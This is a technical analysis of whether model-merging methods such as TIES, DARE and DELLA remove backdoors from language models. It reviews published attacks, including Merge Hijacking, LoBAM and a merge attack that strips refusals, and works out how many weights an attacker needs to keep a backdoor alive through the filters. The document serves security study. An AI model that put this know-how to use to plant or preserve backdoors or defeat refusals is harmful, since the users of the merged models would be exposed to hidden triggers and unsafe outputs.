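| Published TIES, λ = 1 | 0.9 |
| Hugging Face, weight 1 for each model | 0.9 |
| Hugging Face, weight 0.25 for each model | 0.225 |
| FusionBench defaults | 0.45 |
| Plain average | 0.225 |

According to FusionBench's documentation, the best scaling factor for its TIES merges is around 0.3, which would reduce its figure to 0.27, close to the plain average. Summing makes the agreeing changes larger, so users need a smaller coefficient, which also dilutes an unopposed backdoor. *BadMerging* wrote TIES as a sum and used a scaling factor of 0.3, so its experiments are weak evidence about a TIES merge that takes the mean at $\lambda = 1$. PaddleNLP's defaults probably dilute the backdoor too, because it leaves normalisation off and weights the models evenly unless the user sets the weights.

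A guide by Deci, an AI company, describes TIES in MergeKit, the library that most people use, as keeping the group of same-signed entries with the larger total magnitude. Arcee summarises the method as task arithmetic with "sparsification & sign consensus", which doesn't specify when the weights apply or what the divisor is. NVIDIA reproduces MergeKit's code for a linear merge, which divides by the sum of the models' weights if the user turns normalisation on. If MergeKit's TIES merges divide by the weights of only the models that agree, then an entry $a$ from a model with weight $w$ becomes $wa/w = a$ when no other model has a surviving entry at that position. Giving the suspect model a weight of 0.1 would then have no effect on the half of its surviving entries that meet this condition. With normalisation off, those entries would shrink to a tenth of their size.

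## Does dropping weights at random and rescaling the rest remove a backdoor?

DARE drops entries regardless of their size or sign, so an attacker can't get past it by making a change large or by outvoting the other models. But rescaling keeps the expected value of every weight change the same, whether it affects the carrier task or the trigger, so DARE doesn't remove the backdoor on average. Dropping only adds variance, and the amount depends on how many weights carry the backdoor.

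### The mean and variance of a backdoor's effect

Suppose the trigger adds a total of $S$ to some quantity inside the network, such as the input of one neuron, through $m$ changed weights. Weight $j$ contributes $s_j$, its change multiplied by the input it receives. Let $k_j$ be 1 if DARE keeps that weight and 0 if it doesn't. After dropping and rescaling, the effect is

$$\hat S = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{k_j}{1-p}\, s_j .$$

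The average of $k_j$ is $1-p$, so the average of $\hat S$ is $S$. The variance of $k_j$ is $p(1-p)$, and dividing by $1-p$ divides that variance by $(1-p)^2$, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat S) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j^2 .$$

If the weights share the effect equally, each $s_j$ is $S/m$, the sum of squares is $S^2/m$, and the standard deviation is

$$S\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,m}} .$$

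| Drop rate | Standard deviation, 1,000 weights | Standard deviation, 10 weights | Chance that the 10-weight backdoor keeps less than half its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.016 S | 0.16 S | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.021 S | 0.21 S | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.032 S | 0.32 S | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.095 S | 0.95 S | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.31 S | 3.1 S | 90% |

Even a backdoor on ten weights nearly always survives the drop rates of 0.3 and 0.5 that Yu and colleagues used for their released merges. At 0.9 its survival is much less certain, because all ten weights are dropped with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Dropping weights at any of these rates barely affects a backdoor on a thousand weights.

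The weights in a real backdoor won't contribute equally to its effect. The formula still holds if $m$ is replaced by an effective number of weights, $(\sum s_j)^2 / \sum s_j^2$. If ten weights carry half of the effect and 990 carry the other half, the effective number is about 40, and the standard deviation at $p = 0.9$ is 0.48 S, compared with 0.095 S if all 1,000 contributed equally.

The calculation also leaves out the carrier task. DARE drops the carrier's changes along with the backdoor's, which adds noise to the same neurons. If the carrier's contributions at those thousand weights are three times as large as the backdoor's and have random signs, the standard deviation rises from 0.095 S to 0.30 S. This noise could overwhelm a very faint backdoor, but it also affects the carrier task.

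In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that DARE's original justification, an unchanged expected value, isn't enough because a user applies the random dropping only once. They prove a bound on how far a single draw can move a neuron's input. For drop rates above one half, it implies that the input stays within about 2.7 standard deviations (given above) of its original value with at least 95% probability. A backdoor spread equally over 1,000 weights would therefore keep at least 74% of its effect in 95% of merges at $p = 0.9$. For ten weights, the bound is too wide to guarantee that any of the effect survives.

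### One draw settles the matter for each merged model

DARE draws its random mask once, when the user builds the merge. If the mask drops all ten weights of a small backdoor, the trigger fails on every query to that model, and if it keeps them, the trigger works on every query, apart from differences in how strongly each text activates those weights. Another user who merges the same files with a different random seed may get the opposite result.

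With ten equal weights and $p = 0.9$, rescaling multiplies each surviving weight by ten, so a single survivor restores the full effect $S$. No weight survives in 35% of draws, and exactly one survives in 39%. In the other 26%, two or more survive, and the backdoor is at least twice as strong as the attacker made it.

Random dropping can therefore let a backdoor work when the merging coefficient alone would have disabled it. Suppose the user averages three models and the backdoor needs half of its original effect, S, to work. A plain average leaves it 0.33 S, so it always fails. With DARE, each surviving weight contributes 0.33 S, so the backdoor works when at least two survive, which happens in 26% of draws.

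An attack success rate measured on one DARE merge is thus a result for one mask. Yuan and colleagues report that their attack succeeds about 94% of the time under DARE and 100% under the plain weighted sum, but they give one figure per task for each merge, which doesn't show how much the rate would vary between masks.

At moderate settings, the choice of random mask has little effect on ordinary skills. Tung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging*, rebuilt DARE and DARE-TIES merges with three different masks, and the spread in benchmark scores was only 0.27 to 0.46 points. At extreme settings the spread can be wider. When Deng and colleagues dropped 99% of the changes to BERT, a small text model, its score on a paraphrase test had a standard deviation of 6 points over four runs. Neither result is much evidence about a backdoor that relies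 on a few dozen weights, since useful skills probably rely on far more.

### The conflict between trimming and random dropping

Concentrating a backdoor in a few large weight changes helps it survive trimming and the sign election but makes it more fragile under random dropping. Spreading it out has the opposite effect. An attacker who doesn't know which method the user will choose has to allow for both.

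Deng and colleagues tested the same trade-off on useful skills. They trained a two-layer network on one image dataset and fine-tuned it on another while penalising weight changes. An $L_1$ penalty, which favours a few larger changes, made the network more fragile under DARE but more robust when they kept only the largest changes. An $L_2$ penalty, which discourages large changes, helped under DARE.

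Larger models gave similar results, although the changes there were also smaller overall. After DARE dropped 99% of the changes, BERT's accuracy on a two-way sentiment test was 51%, about the level of guessing, but it was 88% if the fine-tuning had used the $L_2$ penalty. Keeping only the largest 1% of changes also gave 51%, or 83% if the fine-tuning had used the $L_1$ penalty.

For backdoors, though, the conflict leaves the attacker a lot of room. Trimming left almost all of the 1,000 large changes in the earlier example in place, and at $p = 0.9$ random dropping gives their combined effect a standard deviation of only 0.095 S. To keep the standard deviation below a quarter of the effect, an attacker needs

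$$m \ge \frac{16\,p}{1-p},$$

which is 16 weights at $p = 0.5$, 144 at $p = 0.9$ and about 1,600 at $p = 0.99$. A TIES merge of a model with seven billion weights keeps 1.4 billion entries at the recommended setting. A backdoor on several thousand large changes is concentrated enough for trimming and spread widely enough for dropping.

The conflict only hurts a backdoor whose effect depends on a few dozen weights or fewer. A backdoor might end up this way by accident, for example if a thousand changed weights detect the trigger but the outcome depends on a handful of others that their signal must pass through.

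### Merges that use both filters

The two procedures called DARE-TIES affect a backdoor differently. When four models each kept 20% of their entries by trimming, a spread backdoor retained about half of its projection. If random dropping with $p = 0.8$ replaces trimming, as in the LFM2 report, the backdoor loses nothing on average before the election, so under the same assumptions it retains about 74%. Where only the attacker's entry remains after dropping, it enters the merged model at five times its original size.

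When random dropping comes before trimming, as in Yu and colleagues' order, the backdoor survives equally well if the drop rate is high enough that trimming removes only zeros. With a drop rate of 0.2 and TIES keeping 20% of all entries, trimming keeps the largest quarter of the surviving weights. A backdoor spread over many weights then keeps about 72% of its projection on average before the sign election, compared with 65% under trimming alone. The projection is higher because the dropped weights count toward the 80% that trimming removes, so trimming removes fewer nonzero weights. A backdoor on ten large weights doesn't benefit from this, and random dropping makes its projection vary.

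DELLA drops small entries more often than large ones. It also rescales the entries it keeps to compensate, according to *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (2025), a review of merging methods. If it divides each of these entries by its probability of being kept, the expected effect of a backdoor is again unchanged until the sign election.

DELLA also eases the attacker's conflict. Large changes are safer because DELLA rarely drops them, and small changes are safe if there are many of them. For example, if DELLA drops the largest entries with probability 0.2 and the smallest with probability 0.8, a backdoor on ten of the largest entries has a standard deviation of 0.16 S, and one on a thousand of the smallest has a standard deviation of 0.06 S.

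Some variants of DARE shrink a backdoor's expected effect. Deng and colleagues found that at a 99% drop rate the usual rescaling factor of 100 is too large, and that factors of about 55 and 30 worked best on two language tests. Those factors would leave about 56% and 30% of the backdoor's expected effect. The carrier task shrinks equally, so the lower rescaling factor acts like a smaller merging coefficient.

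Leaving out the rescaling shrinks everything further. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, merged four specialised versions of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. The plain sum kept 42% of the specialists' gains, but dropping 90% of the changes without rescaling kept only 22%. DARE with rescaling didn't improve general accuracy over the plain sum at any setting they tried, so users may have little reason to prefer it for usefulness either.

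### How much dropping fine-tuned models tolerate

Yu and colleagues tested drop rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and then 0.99, on language models for instructions, mathematics and code, and on smaller text classifiers. Most of the models lost little performance at 0.9. At 0.99, WizardMath still worked with 70 billion weights but failed with 7 or 13 billion. This fits the variance formula if more weights share each skill in a larger model, although Yu and colleagues didn't test that explanation. An attacker who backdoors a larger model also has more weights to spread the backdoor over.

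One exception was WizardLM-70B, a general instruction-following model, whose performance fell sharply at a drop rate of 0.9 despite its size. Yu and colleagues suggest that following general instructions needs more of the fine-tuning changes, and that these changes depend on one another, so removing most of them breaks the dependencies. If so, a backdoor that needs many weights to act together might also break at a lower drop rate than predicted by a calculation that treats each weight's contribution as independent.

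DARE's rescaling is correct only because the dropping is random. Yu and colleagues also tried removing the smallest 70% of the changes in 7-billion-weight models and multiplying the rest by $1/(1-0.7)$, or about 3.3. The score on a set of school mathematics problems was 46.7 without the multiplication and 0.4 with it. In the Gaussian calculation, the largest 30% of entries account for 78% of the projection, so multiplying them by 3.3 makes the projection about 2.6 times its original size. A user who rescales a trimmed merge by DARE's factor would amplify the backdoor in the same way, and would probably ruin the model too.

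Randomly dropping weight changes fails quickly when the changes are large. Deng and colleagues measured an average change of 0.0004 to 0.0007 in three mathematics models and 0.017 in a fourth, MetaMath-llema-7B, which had additional training on a large collection of mathematical text. The fourth model gave the following results on the same school mathematics problems.

| Share of changes removed | DARE | Removing the smallest changes |
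|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| 10% | 51% | 63% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |
| 50% | 0% | 47.5% |

Amplifying a backdoor, as attackers often do, can make it more likely to survive random dropping. In the formula above, doubling every backdoor change doubles both $S$ and its standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same, but the trigger needs the same effect as before to work. If a ten-weight backdoor needs half of its original effect, doubling it lowers the chance of failure at $p = 0.5$ from about 5% to 1%. At $p = 0.9$ the chance stays at 35%, because the backdoor fails only when all ten weights are dropped, and amplification can't help then.

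The extra noise instead affects the rest of the model, whose signals haven't doubled. Large changes probably break ordinary performance because the base model's computations have to tolerate noise that grows with the size of the changes in the task vector. Yuan and colleagues double their backdoor vector by default, whereas the changes in MetaMath-llema-7B are more than twenty times the usual size. Doubling a backdoor vector is therefore unlikely to make DARE fail unless its changes were already very large. If DARE did fail, the user would notice a broken model rather than get a working one with the backdoor removed.

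### Where the linear calculation stops holding

The reasoning above treats the backdoor's effect as a sum, as does Yu and colleagues' proof, which covers only the linear parts of a network. A neuron's activation function is not linear, so its average output can differ from its output at the average input.

Suppose a neuron outputs only the part of its input above 0.5 S. The intact backdoor then produces an output of 0.5 S. With ten weights and $p = 0.9$, the output is zero for 35% of masks but averages 0.67 S over all masks. In this example, dropping and rescaling increases the backdoor's expected effect after one neuron.

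Depth adds further variance. If the trigger's signal passes through ten layers, and a separate group of 1,000 changed weights has to carry it in each one, the variations multiply. A standard deviation of 9.5% per layer at $p = 0.9$ becomes about 31% after ten. With ten weights per layer, the signal vanishes completely in 58% of draws after only two layers. Unchanged base weights may carry part of the signal, which would lower both figures. Normalisation layers, which keep the scale of a network's signals steady, may also help. In the two-layer experiment of Deng and colleagues, accuracy under DARE fell faster without them.

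DARE also moves the weights a long way. The expected squared distance between the original task vector and the dropped and rescaled one is $p/(1-p)$ times the task vector's squared length. At $p = 0.9$ the dropped version is therefore about three times as far from the fine-tuned model as the base model is. In *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024), the change in a model's loss, its error on some task, after an edit $\Delta$ to the fine-tuned weights $W$ is

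$$\mathcal{L}(W+\Delta) - \mathcal{L}(W) = \int_0^1 \nabla \mathcal{L}(W + t\Delta)\cdot \Delta \; dt .$$

A linear approximation uses the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ at the start of the path for the whole path, which is only reliable near $W$, so it may not hold for an edit this large. Useful skills survive anyway, probably because a random edit mostly points in directions that don't affect them.

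The high similarity that Yu and colleagues measured between activations before and after dropping supports this for ordinary inputs. They did not make this comparison on a backdoored model or on inputs with a trigger. A trigger may depend on a direction that contributes little to the overall activation, so that direction could be lost even when the cosine similarity is 0.95.

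## What do experiments show when only the merge algorithm changes?

A backdoor that works in the attacker's model may fail after a TIES or DARE merge for reasons other than trimming, sign election or random weight dropping. Merging also scales down the attacker's task vector and adds other models' changes to it, and a plain weighted sum does both without any of these steps. Experimenters can attribute the failure to these steps only if the attack success rate is higher when they merge the same models with a plain weighted sum.

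Several published experiments compare merge algorithms, but few keep merge strength constant. The same merging coefficient can give a strong merge with one method and a weak one with another, for example because some software averages the entries that survive TIES and some adds them.

### Ordinary backdoors already fail under the plain sum

BadNets is a standard attack that trains a model on examples pairing a trigger with the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues used it to plant a backdoor in three language models with seven or eight billion weights each (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B). They merged each with two clean models, giving every model a coefficient of one third. The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs before merging and on none after a plain weighted sum. It also worked on none under DARE, DELLA and Breadcrumbs, but this doesn't show that their filtering removes backdoors,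 because the weighted sum alone was enough to eliminate this one.

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues got the same result from ordinary fine-tuning with the attack as an added training goal. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% under the plain sum and was also 0% under TIES, DELLA and AIM, which rescales each weight using the models' activations.

Most of this loss probably comes from scaling down the attacker's changes, since adding clean models' changes seems to do less damage. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues kept the coefficient at 0.3 and raised the number of merged image classifiers from two to eight, and their attack's success fell only from 100% to 92.5%. In *RogueMerge*, raising the clean models' coefficients from 0.3 to between 0.4 and 0.5, with the attacker's held fixed, lowered that attack's success from 99.3% to 85.5%. But both attacks are designed to work at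 small coefficients, so adding clean models may weaken an ordinary backdoor more.

### TIES on image classifiers

The image experiments in *BadMerging* merged six CLIP models at a time, one backdoored and five clean, with a coefficient of 0.3 for both the plain sum and TIES. The table gives results for a backdoored model whose carrier task was CIFAR100, a 100-class image dataset.

| Attack | Before merging | Plain weighted sum | TIES |
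|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Dynamic Backdoor, which trains the trigger along with the model | 100% | 20.9% | 12.9% |
| BadMerging, training method only | 100% | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| BadMerging, optimised trigger only | 0.5% | 18.2% | 52.3% |
| BadMerging, complete | 100% | 98.1% | 99.3% |

For Dynamic Backdoor, the plain sum accounts for 79 of the 87 points lost, and TIES takes the other eight. When the carrier task was ImageNet100, another set of 100 image classes, TIES took more: success fell from 100% to 25% under the plain sum and to 5.5% under TIES. (These figures also correct the statement in the paper's introduction, repeated earlier, that every existing attack stayed below 20% after merging.)

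TIES weakens ordinary backdoors here, and the fourth row suggests how. In that variant, the attacker contributes an ordinary clean model and relies on a trigger pattern optimised to fool the original pre-trained CLIP. Such a trigger should work better the closer the merged model stays to the pre-trained one, and its success nearly tripled under TIES. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that TIES leaves the merged model closer to the pre-trained weights. Average accuracy over the six tasks was slightly lower for a clean TIES merge (75.0%) than for a clean plain sum (76.5%), compared with 59.1% for the pre-trained model.

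TIES therefore behaved much like a plain sum with a smaller coefficient, as the idealised calculation for a spread backdoor predicted. *BadMerging* doesn't compare the two methods at equal accuracy, so the eight or twenty points aren't evidence that trimming or sign election itself helps.

TIES barely weakens the complete attack, which combines the optimised trigger with the special training method. When the attacker targeted classes from the clean models' tasks, the largest drop was six points, from 96.3% to 90.3%, for a class of car. For four target classes from other tasks, the change was at most about two points.

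The size of the weight changes matters for stronger attacks too. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the BadMerging attack on a larger CLIP model, again with five clean models in each merge. Success on the attacker's own task was 98.6% when the attacker retrained every weight, but only 47 to 59% with LoRA. The LoRA models lay 4 to 8 units from the pre-trained weights, and the fully retrained model lay 129 units away. Their attack, LoBAM, compensates by scaling up the backdoor vector before adding it to a clean model, and its success rate exceeded 98% on CIFAR100. Later experiments on language models used LoBAM as a comparison, and they are informative because its success rate there often falls between 0 and 100%.

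### DARE and its relatives on language models

Yuan and colleagues tested LoBAM and their own attack, Merge Hijacking, with four merge methods. They merged models for the three tasks described earlier (paraphrases, question matching and hate speech). DARE's drop rate was 0.2, and the LoBAM rows below use a multiplier of 2. All figures are attack success rates on the paraphrase task, which the attacker used as the carrier.

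| Attack and model | Plain weighted sum | DARE | DELLA | Breadcrumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoBAM, Llama-3-8B | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| LoBAM, Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 73.6% | 73.2% | 72.4% |
| LoBAM, Mistral-7B | 87.6% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| Merge Hijacking, Llama-3-8B | 100% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 92.6% |
| Merge Hijacking, Qwen-7B | 100% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 90.2% |
| Merge Hijacking, Mistral-7B | 100% | 93.4% | 94.4% | 90.2% |

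LoBAM worked on every triggered input before merging. On Qwen-7B, merging by plain sum lowered its success rate to 75.6%, and DARE lowered it to 73.6%. With 500 test inputs, a rate near 75% has a standard error of about two points, so a single two-point difference is weak evidence. It is more convincing that the attack succeeded less often with each of the three filters than with the plain sum on all three tasks. But the tasks share one merged model, so they aren't three independent tests.

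The filters weakened Merge Hijacking slightly more, by 4 to 10 points. Breadcrumbs weakened it the most on every model, perhaps because it sets the largest weight changes to zero as well as the smallest, and Merge Hijacking relies on an enlarged backdoor vector. However, the Breadcrumbs figures for Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B are identical on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error, so I would not rely much on the exact size of that drop.

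This experiment used a low DARE drop rate of 0.2. Even a backdoor that depends on ten weights should nearly always survive at that rate, so a loss of a few points is weak evidence about the higher rates that Yu and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues didn't test TIES.

LoBAM's results for Llama-3-8B show that an attack with 0% success under a filter can succeed when its strength is increased. With a multiplier of 3.5 instead of 2, its success rate was 100% under all four methods. However, the attacker's model got none of the paraphrase questions right before merging, so a careful user would have rejected it.

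### Under TIES, a weakened backdoor can do better

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues used MergeKit to merge four models, with Llama-3-8B as the base model. The four were trained for following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions. The clean models' coefficients were 0.3, and each merge method used its default settings. The instruction-following model carried a backdoor triggered by the made-up word "GoodMagic", and the attack succeeded if the output contained Google's web address.

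They measured success separately on 100 triggered inputs from the carrier task and on 300 from the other three tasks.

| Merge method | LoBAM, carrier task | LoBAM, other tasks | RogueMerge, carrier task | RogueMerge, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 13% | 38.7% | 100% | 99% |
| TIES | 26% | 69.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| DELLA | 45% | 73.7% | 100% | 100% |
| AIM | 6% | 25.3% | 100% | 99% |

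LoBAM was about twice as successful under TIES as under the plain sum, and even more successful under DELLA. The increase on the carrier task, from 13 to 26 successes out of 100, could partly be luck, but the increase on the other tasks, from about 116 to 209 out of 300, is far too large to be explained by chance.

This reverses the image results, where TIES lowered the success of every ordinary attack. One reason could be the scale of the merge. The *BadMerging* experiments multiplied the sum of the surviving entries by 0.3, whereas MergeKit may let an unopposed entry through at full strength, as the sign-election section explained. But then the useful skill in the same position should also have become stronger, and it did not. In clean merges, the instruction-following score was 29.7 under both the plain sum and TIES, between 20.3 for the base model and 45.9 for the specialist.

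LoBAM's unusually large changes may be a better explanation. Multiplying the backdoor vector helps its entries survive trimming and win the sign election, while the smaller changes from the skill that carries the backdoor disappear. TIES would then keep more of the backdoor than of the skill. No one has checked this directly on the LoBAM models, for example by counting the backdoor entries that survive.

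DELLA's gain may come partly from a stronger merge. The clean score for following instructions rose to 33.0 under DELLA, so the model in the attacker's position may have had more influence on the merged model. But a three-point difference on a few hundred test questions isn't strong evidence. Yuan and colleagues found that DELLA lowered LoBAM's success on Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, so its effect evidently depends on the settings or the models.

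The LoBAM model used here would also have aroused suspicion, because before merging its instruction-following score was only 71% of the base model's. A clean specialist reached 226% of the base model's score, and the RogueMerge attacker's model reached 232%.

RogueMerge, which Zhang and colleagues train against simulated merges, doesn't give a useful ranking of the filters because it works almost perfectly under all of them. It scored 100% on the carrier task and 96.3% on the others under DARE, and 100% and 98.3% under Breadcrumbs. The lower DARE figure is a loss of about eight successes out of 300. Default settings don't determine how strongly DARE filters, since the method has no standard drop rate.

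### Attacks without a trigger vary more with the merge method

Zhang and colleagues also adapted RogueMerge to make the merged model answer harmful requests that it should refuse. This variant needs no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but it leaves more room to see differences between merge methods. The merges included a fifth model trained for safety. They were tested on 100 requests that resembled the attacker's training data and 300 from different collections.

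| Merge method | Similar requests: clean merge | Similar requests: attacked merge | Other requests: clean merge | Other requests: attacked merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 3% | 76% | 18.3% | 67.7% |
| TIES | 2% | 92% | 36.3% | 72.3% |
| DARE | 2% | 89% | 26.7% | 66.3% |
| DELLA | 1% | 54% | 20.3% | 61.3% |
| Breadcrumbs | 1% | 80% | 32.0% | 72.3% |

On the similar requests, TIES and DARE raised attack success by 16 and 13 points over the plain sum, and DELLA lowered it by 22. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to DELLA's sampling by size, which they think discards critical parts of the attack. That explanation can't be general, because DELLA more than tripled LoBAM's success on its carrier task.

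On the other requests, TIES doubled the share of harmful ones that a clean merge answered, from 18.3 to 36.3%. The attack added 49 points under the plain sum but only 36 under TIES. Comparing only the attacked merges would make TIES seem to strengthen the attack, because the filter weakened the model's refusals even without an attacker.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, studied a different attack on refusals, which they call TrojanMerge. The attacker publishes two altered models, neither of which contains a trigger. The user has to merge both for the alterations to add up to a change that removes most refusals. They tested the attack by counting harmful answers to 520 prompts.

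| Model family | Clean models, plain sum | Altered models, plain sum | Altered models, DARE | Altered models, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.9% | 71.9% | 76.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 | 3.1% | 81.0% | 80.1% | 88.1% |
| Mistral | 24.0% | 85.4% | 74.2% | 83.1% |

The average over the three families is 79% under both the plain sum and TIES, and 77% under DARE. But where Li and colleagues don't specify merge settings, they say they tried combinations and kept the one that gave the most harmful answers. The columns therefore compare the worst merge found with each method, and a user with other settings might get a much safer model.

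The results at other settings are more useful because only this experiment in the group varies the strength of both TIES and DARE. With TIES, keeping the largest 10% of each task vector gave 56% harmful answers on Llama 3, and keeping 50% gave 88.1%. On Mistral, the share of harmful answers stayed between 76% and 84%. With DARE, a drop rate of 0.8 cut the share to 14.2% on Llama 3, but on Mistral it stayed above 63% at every drop rate tested.

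The fall to 14.2% is the largest under DARE in any of these experiments, but it may not mean that DARE removed the attack. DARE can ruin models whose weight changes are large, and a model too damaged to answer coherently also gives few harmful answers. Li and colleagues measured general knowledge only for merges made with the plain sum, so those measurements can't show whether the DARE merge was damaged.

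Random dropping is also likely to hurt this attack in particular, because each altered model hides its part of the harmful change behind other changes, and the two models' changes add up to the intended result only if both arrive. With independent masks at a drop rate of 0.8, both models' entries survive at 4% of weights. Rescaling keeps the sum correct on average, but the noise grows with the size of the hidden parts rather than the size of the change they add up to. A backdoor contained in one model doesn't depend on this pairing, so the Llama 3 result probably overstates what DARE would do to it.

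The scaling coefficient mattered as much as trimming or random dropping. On Llama 3, scaling the whole merged weight change by 0.4, with no trimming or dropping, lowered the attack success rate to about 20%.

### Merge Hijacking scores 100% in one paper and 0% in another

Yuan and colleagues report 100% success for Merge Hijacking on Llama-3-8B under the plain weighted sum and over 90% under every filter they tried. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the attack on the same base model and got 0% under the plain sum, TIES, DELLA and AIM. The filters can't explain the disagreement, because the results differ by 100 percentage points even under the plain sum, which uses no filter.

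| | Original experiment | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Models merged | Three | Four |
| Kind of task | Classification with short answers | Mostly longer written answers |
| Training examples per model | 500, used four times | 20,000, used once |
| Merging coefficients | One third each | 0.3 for the clean models |
| Data for finding the backdoor vector | Four small datasets, 20% poisoned | One other task's dataset, 50% attack data |
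| Trigger | "MG" | "GoodMagic" |
| Target output | The word "merging" | Google's web address |
| What counts as success | The model gives the target output | The output contains the exact target |
| Success under the plain sum | 100% | 0% |

The coefficients are too similar to explain the gap. Yuan and colleagues still found a high attack success rate when they lowered the attacker's coefficient to 0.2, with the three coefficients summing to one.

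Scoring doesn't explain it either, since a rule that accepts the target anywhere in the output is, if anything, more generous. The target is longer than one word, and Yuan and colleagues found that success fell as the target got longer. They attributed this to merged models having learned to give short answers, which would matter less in the reproduction. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that small errors build up as a language model writes token by token, so it can easily get an exact web address wrong. That could lower success, but LoBAM reached 38.7% on the other tasks with the same target and scoring.

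Longer answers and larger training sets don't obviously defeat the attack. Yuan and colleagues also used school mathematics as the carrier task and merged the resulting model with a public programming model. The attack succeeded 97.4% of the time on mathematics and 93.0% on programming. When they merged a malicious model with two public mathematics models, one from NVIDIA, it succeeded 81.2% of the time on paraphrases and 76.8% on school mathematics. Clean models that other people had trained for real use therefore reduced the attack's success by only about a fifth.

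The way the reproduction built the attacker's model is more suspect. The original recipe finds a backdoor vector, thins it out by sampling that favours large entries, doubles it, adds it to the base model and then fine-tunes on the carrier task. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the original hyperparameters, but their description goes straight from extracting the vector to adding it to the base model, without mentioning thinning. In the original experiment, skipping the thinning cut success from 100% to about 33%, and finding the vector with one dataset instead of four cut success to about 87%.

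The size of the backdoor vector also matters, at least on one task. There, the original attack scored 0% on paraphrases without the doubling and 55.6% with a factor of 1.5. On the other two tasks it scored 100% at every factor, including 1, so the reproduction can't simply have missed a threshold on all tasks.

Another possible explanation is the long fine-tuning at the end. The reproduction trained on forty times as many carrier examples as the original, with attack examples mixed in. This could have worn away the injected vector while teaching the model the trigger again through ordinary training. Such a model would score 100% before merging, as the rebuilt one did, and then fail under the plain sum, like BadNets. I prefer this explanation, but it is a guess because neither team varied the amount of fine-tuning after adding the vector.

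Both teams compared their own attack with their reimplementation of a rival's, and reimplemented attacks often do badly in such comparisons. Yuan and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for BadMerging on language models even before merging, so they had failed to plant that backdoor. Zhang and colleagues report that tuning the reimplemented attacks for each goal brought only marginal gains.

The 0% result is good evidence that Merge Hijacking doesn't transfer easily to a new training setup, but weak evidence that merging neutralises it. The experiment with public models is the most relevant to users because the attacker had no part in training those models, and the attack still worked about 80% of the time.

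## How do attackers place a backdoor in weights that pass the filters?

An attacker has to build the backdoor into a single task vector without knowing which filter the user will apply. The calculations above suggest that the backdoor should change more than a few dozen weights, each by much more than the carrier task or the clean models do. To achieve this, published attacks keep only selected entries of the backdoor vector or scale the entries up. Most do both, so it is hard to tell which step made the attack succeed.

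### Merge Hijacking thins out the backdoor vector

Yuan and colleagues extract their backdoor vector from several datasets, so that it holds what the trigger needs on any task. They then randomly drop some of its entries. They rank the entries by absolute size and give each one a probability of being kept, which at their default setting rises from 0.5 for the smallest entry to 0.9 for the largest. They divide each entry they keep by its probability. Finally, they double the vector, add it to the base model and train the resulting model on the carrier task.

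The thinning rule closely resembles DELLA's, except that DELLA ranks entries within each row of a weight matrix, while Yuan and colleagues rank them across the whole vector. The attacker thus applies nearly the same filter to the backdoor vector that a user might later apply to the whole task vector. This gave no visible advantage in the language-model experiments above, where Merge Hijacking did about as well under DELLA as under DARE.

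This kind of thinning leaves a backdoor spread across many weights rather than concentrated in a few large ones. About 70% of the entries remain, whereas TIES keeps 20% at its recommended setting. Dividing each surviving entry by its probability of being kept also doubles the smallest entries but enlarges the largest by only about a tenth, so their sizes become more alike.

### What removing each step did

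Yuan and colleagues ran ablations that removed one step of the attack at a time, using Llama-3-8B and the same three tasks as before. The attack success rate was nearly the same on all three tasks, so the table lists it once. The other columns show the merged model's performance on ordinary inputs.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate | Paraphrases | Question matching | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
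| Clean merge, no attack | – | 77.8% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Complete attack | 100% | 74.2% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Without thinning | about 33% | 65.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| Without the final carrier training | 100% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

Skipping the thinning also damaged ordinary performance. Yuan and colleagues explain that thinning removes noise from the backdoor vector, but the arithmetic doesn't obviously support this. They divide each kept entry by its probability of being kept, so thinning leaves the expected vector unchanged, as DARE does. Any single draw adds random noise, which makes the vector about 10% longer for Gaussian entries at the default setting. Adding noise should not by itself triple an attack's success.

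A second ablation makes the result harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues varied the density, or average share of entries kept, and every value from 0.3 to 0.8 gave 100% success on all three tasks. The added noise is larger than the original vector at a density of 0.3 and small at 0.8. If the amount of thinning doesn't matter in this range, it is odd that going from 0.8 to no thinning should matter so much. There may be a sharp threshold between 0.8 and 1, or the run without thinning may have gone badly for some other reason. The paper gives one figure per task for each setting, so it is hard to know how much the results vary between training runs.

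All of these merges used the plain weighted sum. They therefore can't show that thinning helps a backdoor to pass a filter.

Even without the final training, which could have repaired the backdoor after the attacker thinned it, the backdoor worked on every triggered input at a density of 0.7. It evidently doesn't depend on a few weights that one unlucky random draw could remove, which is consistent with its small losses under DARE.

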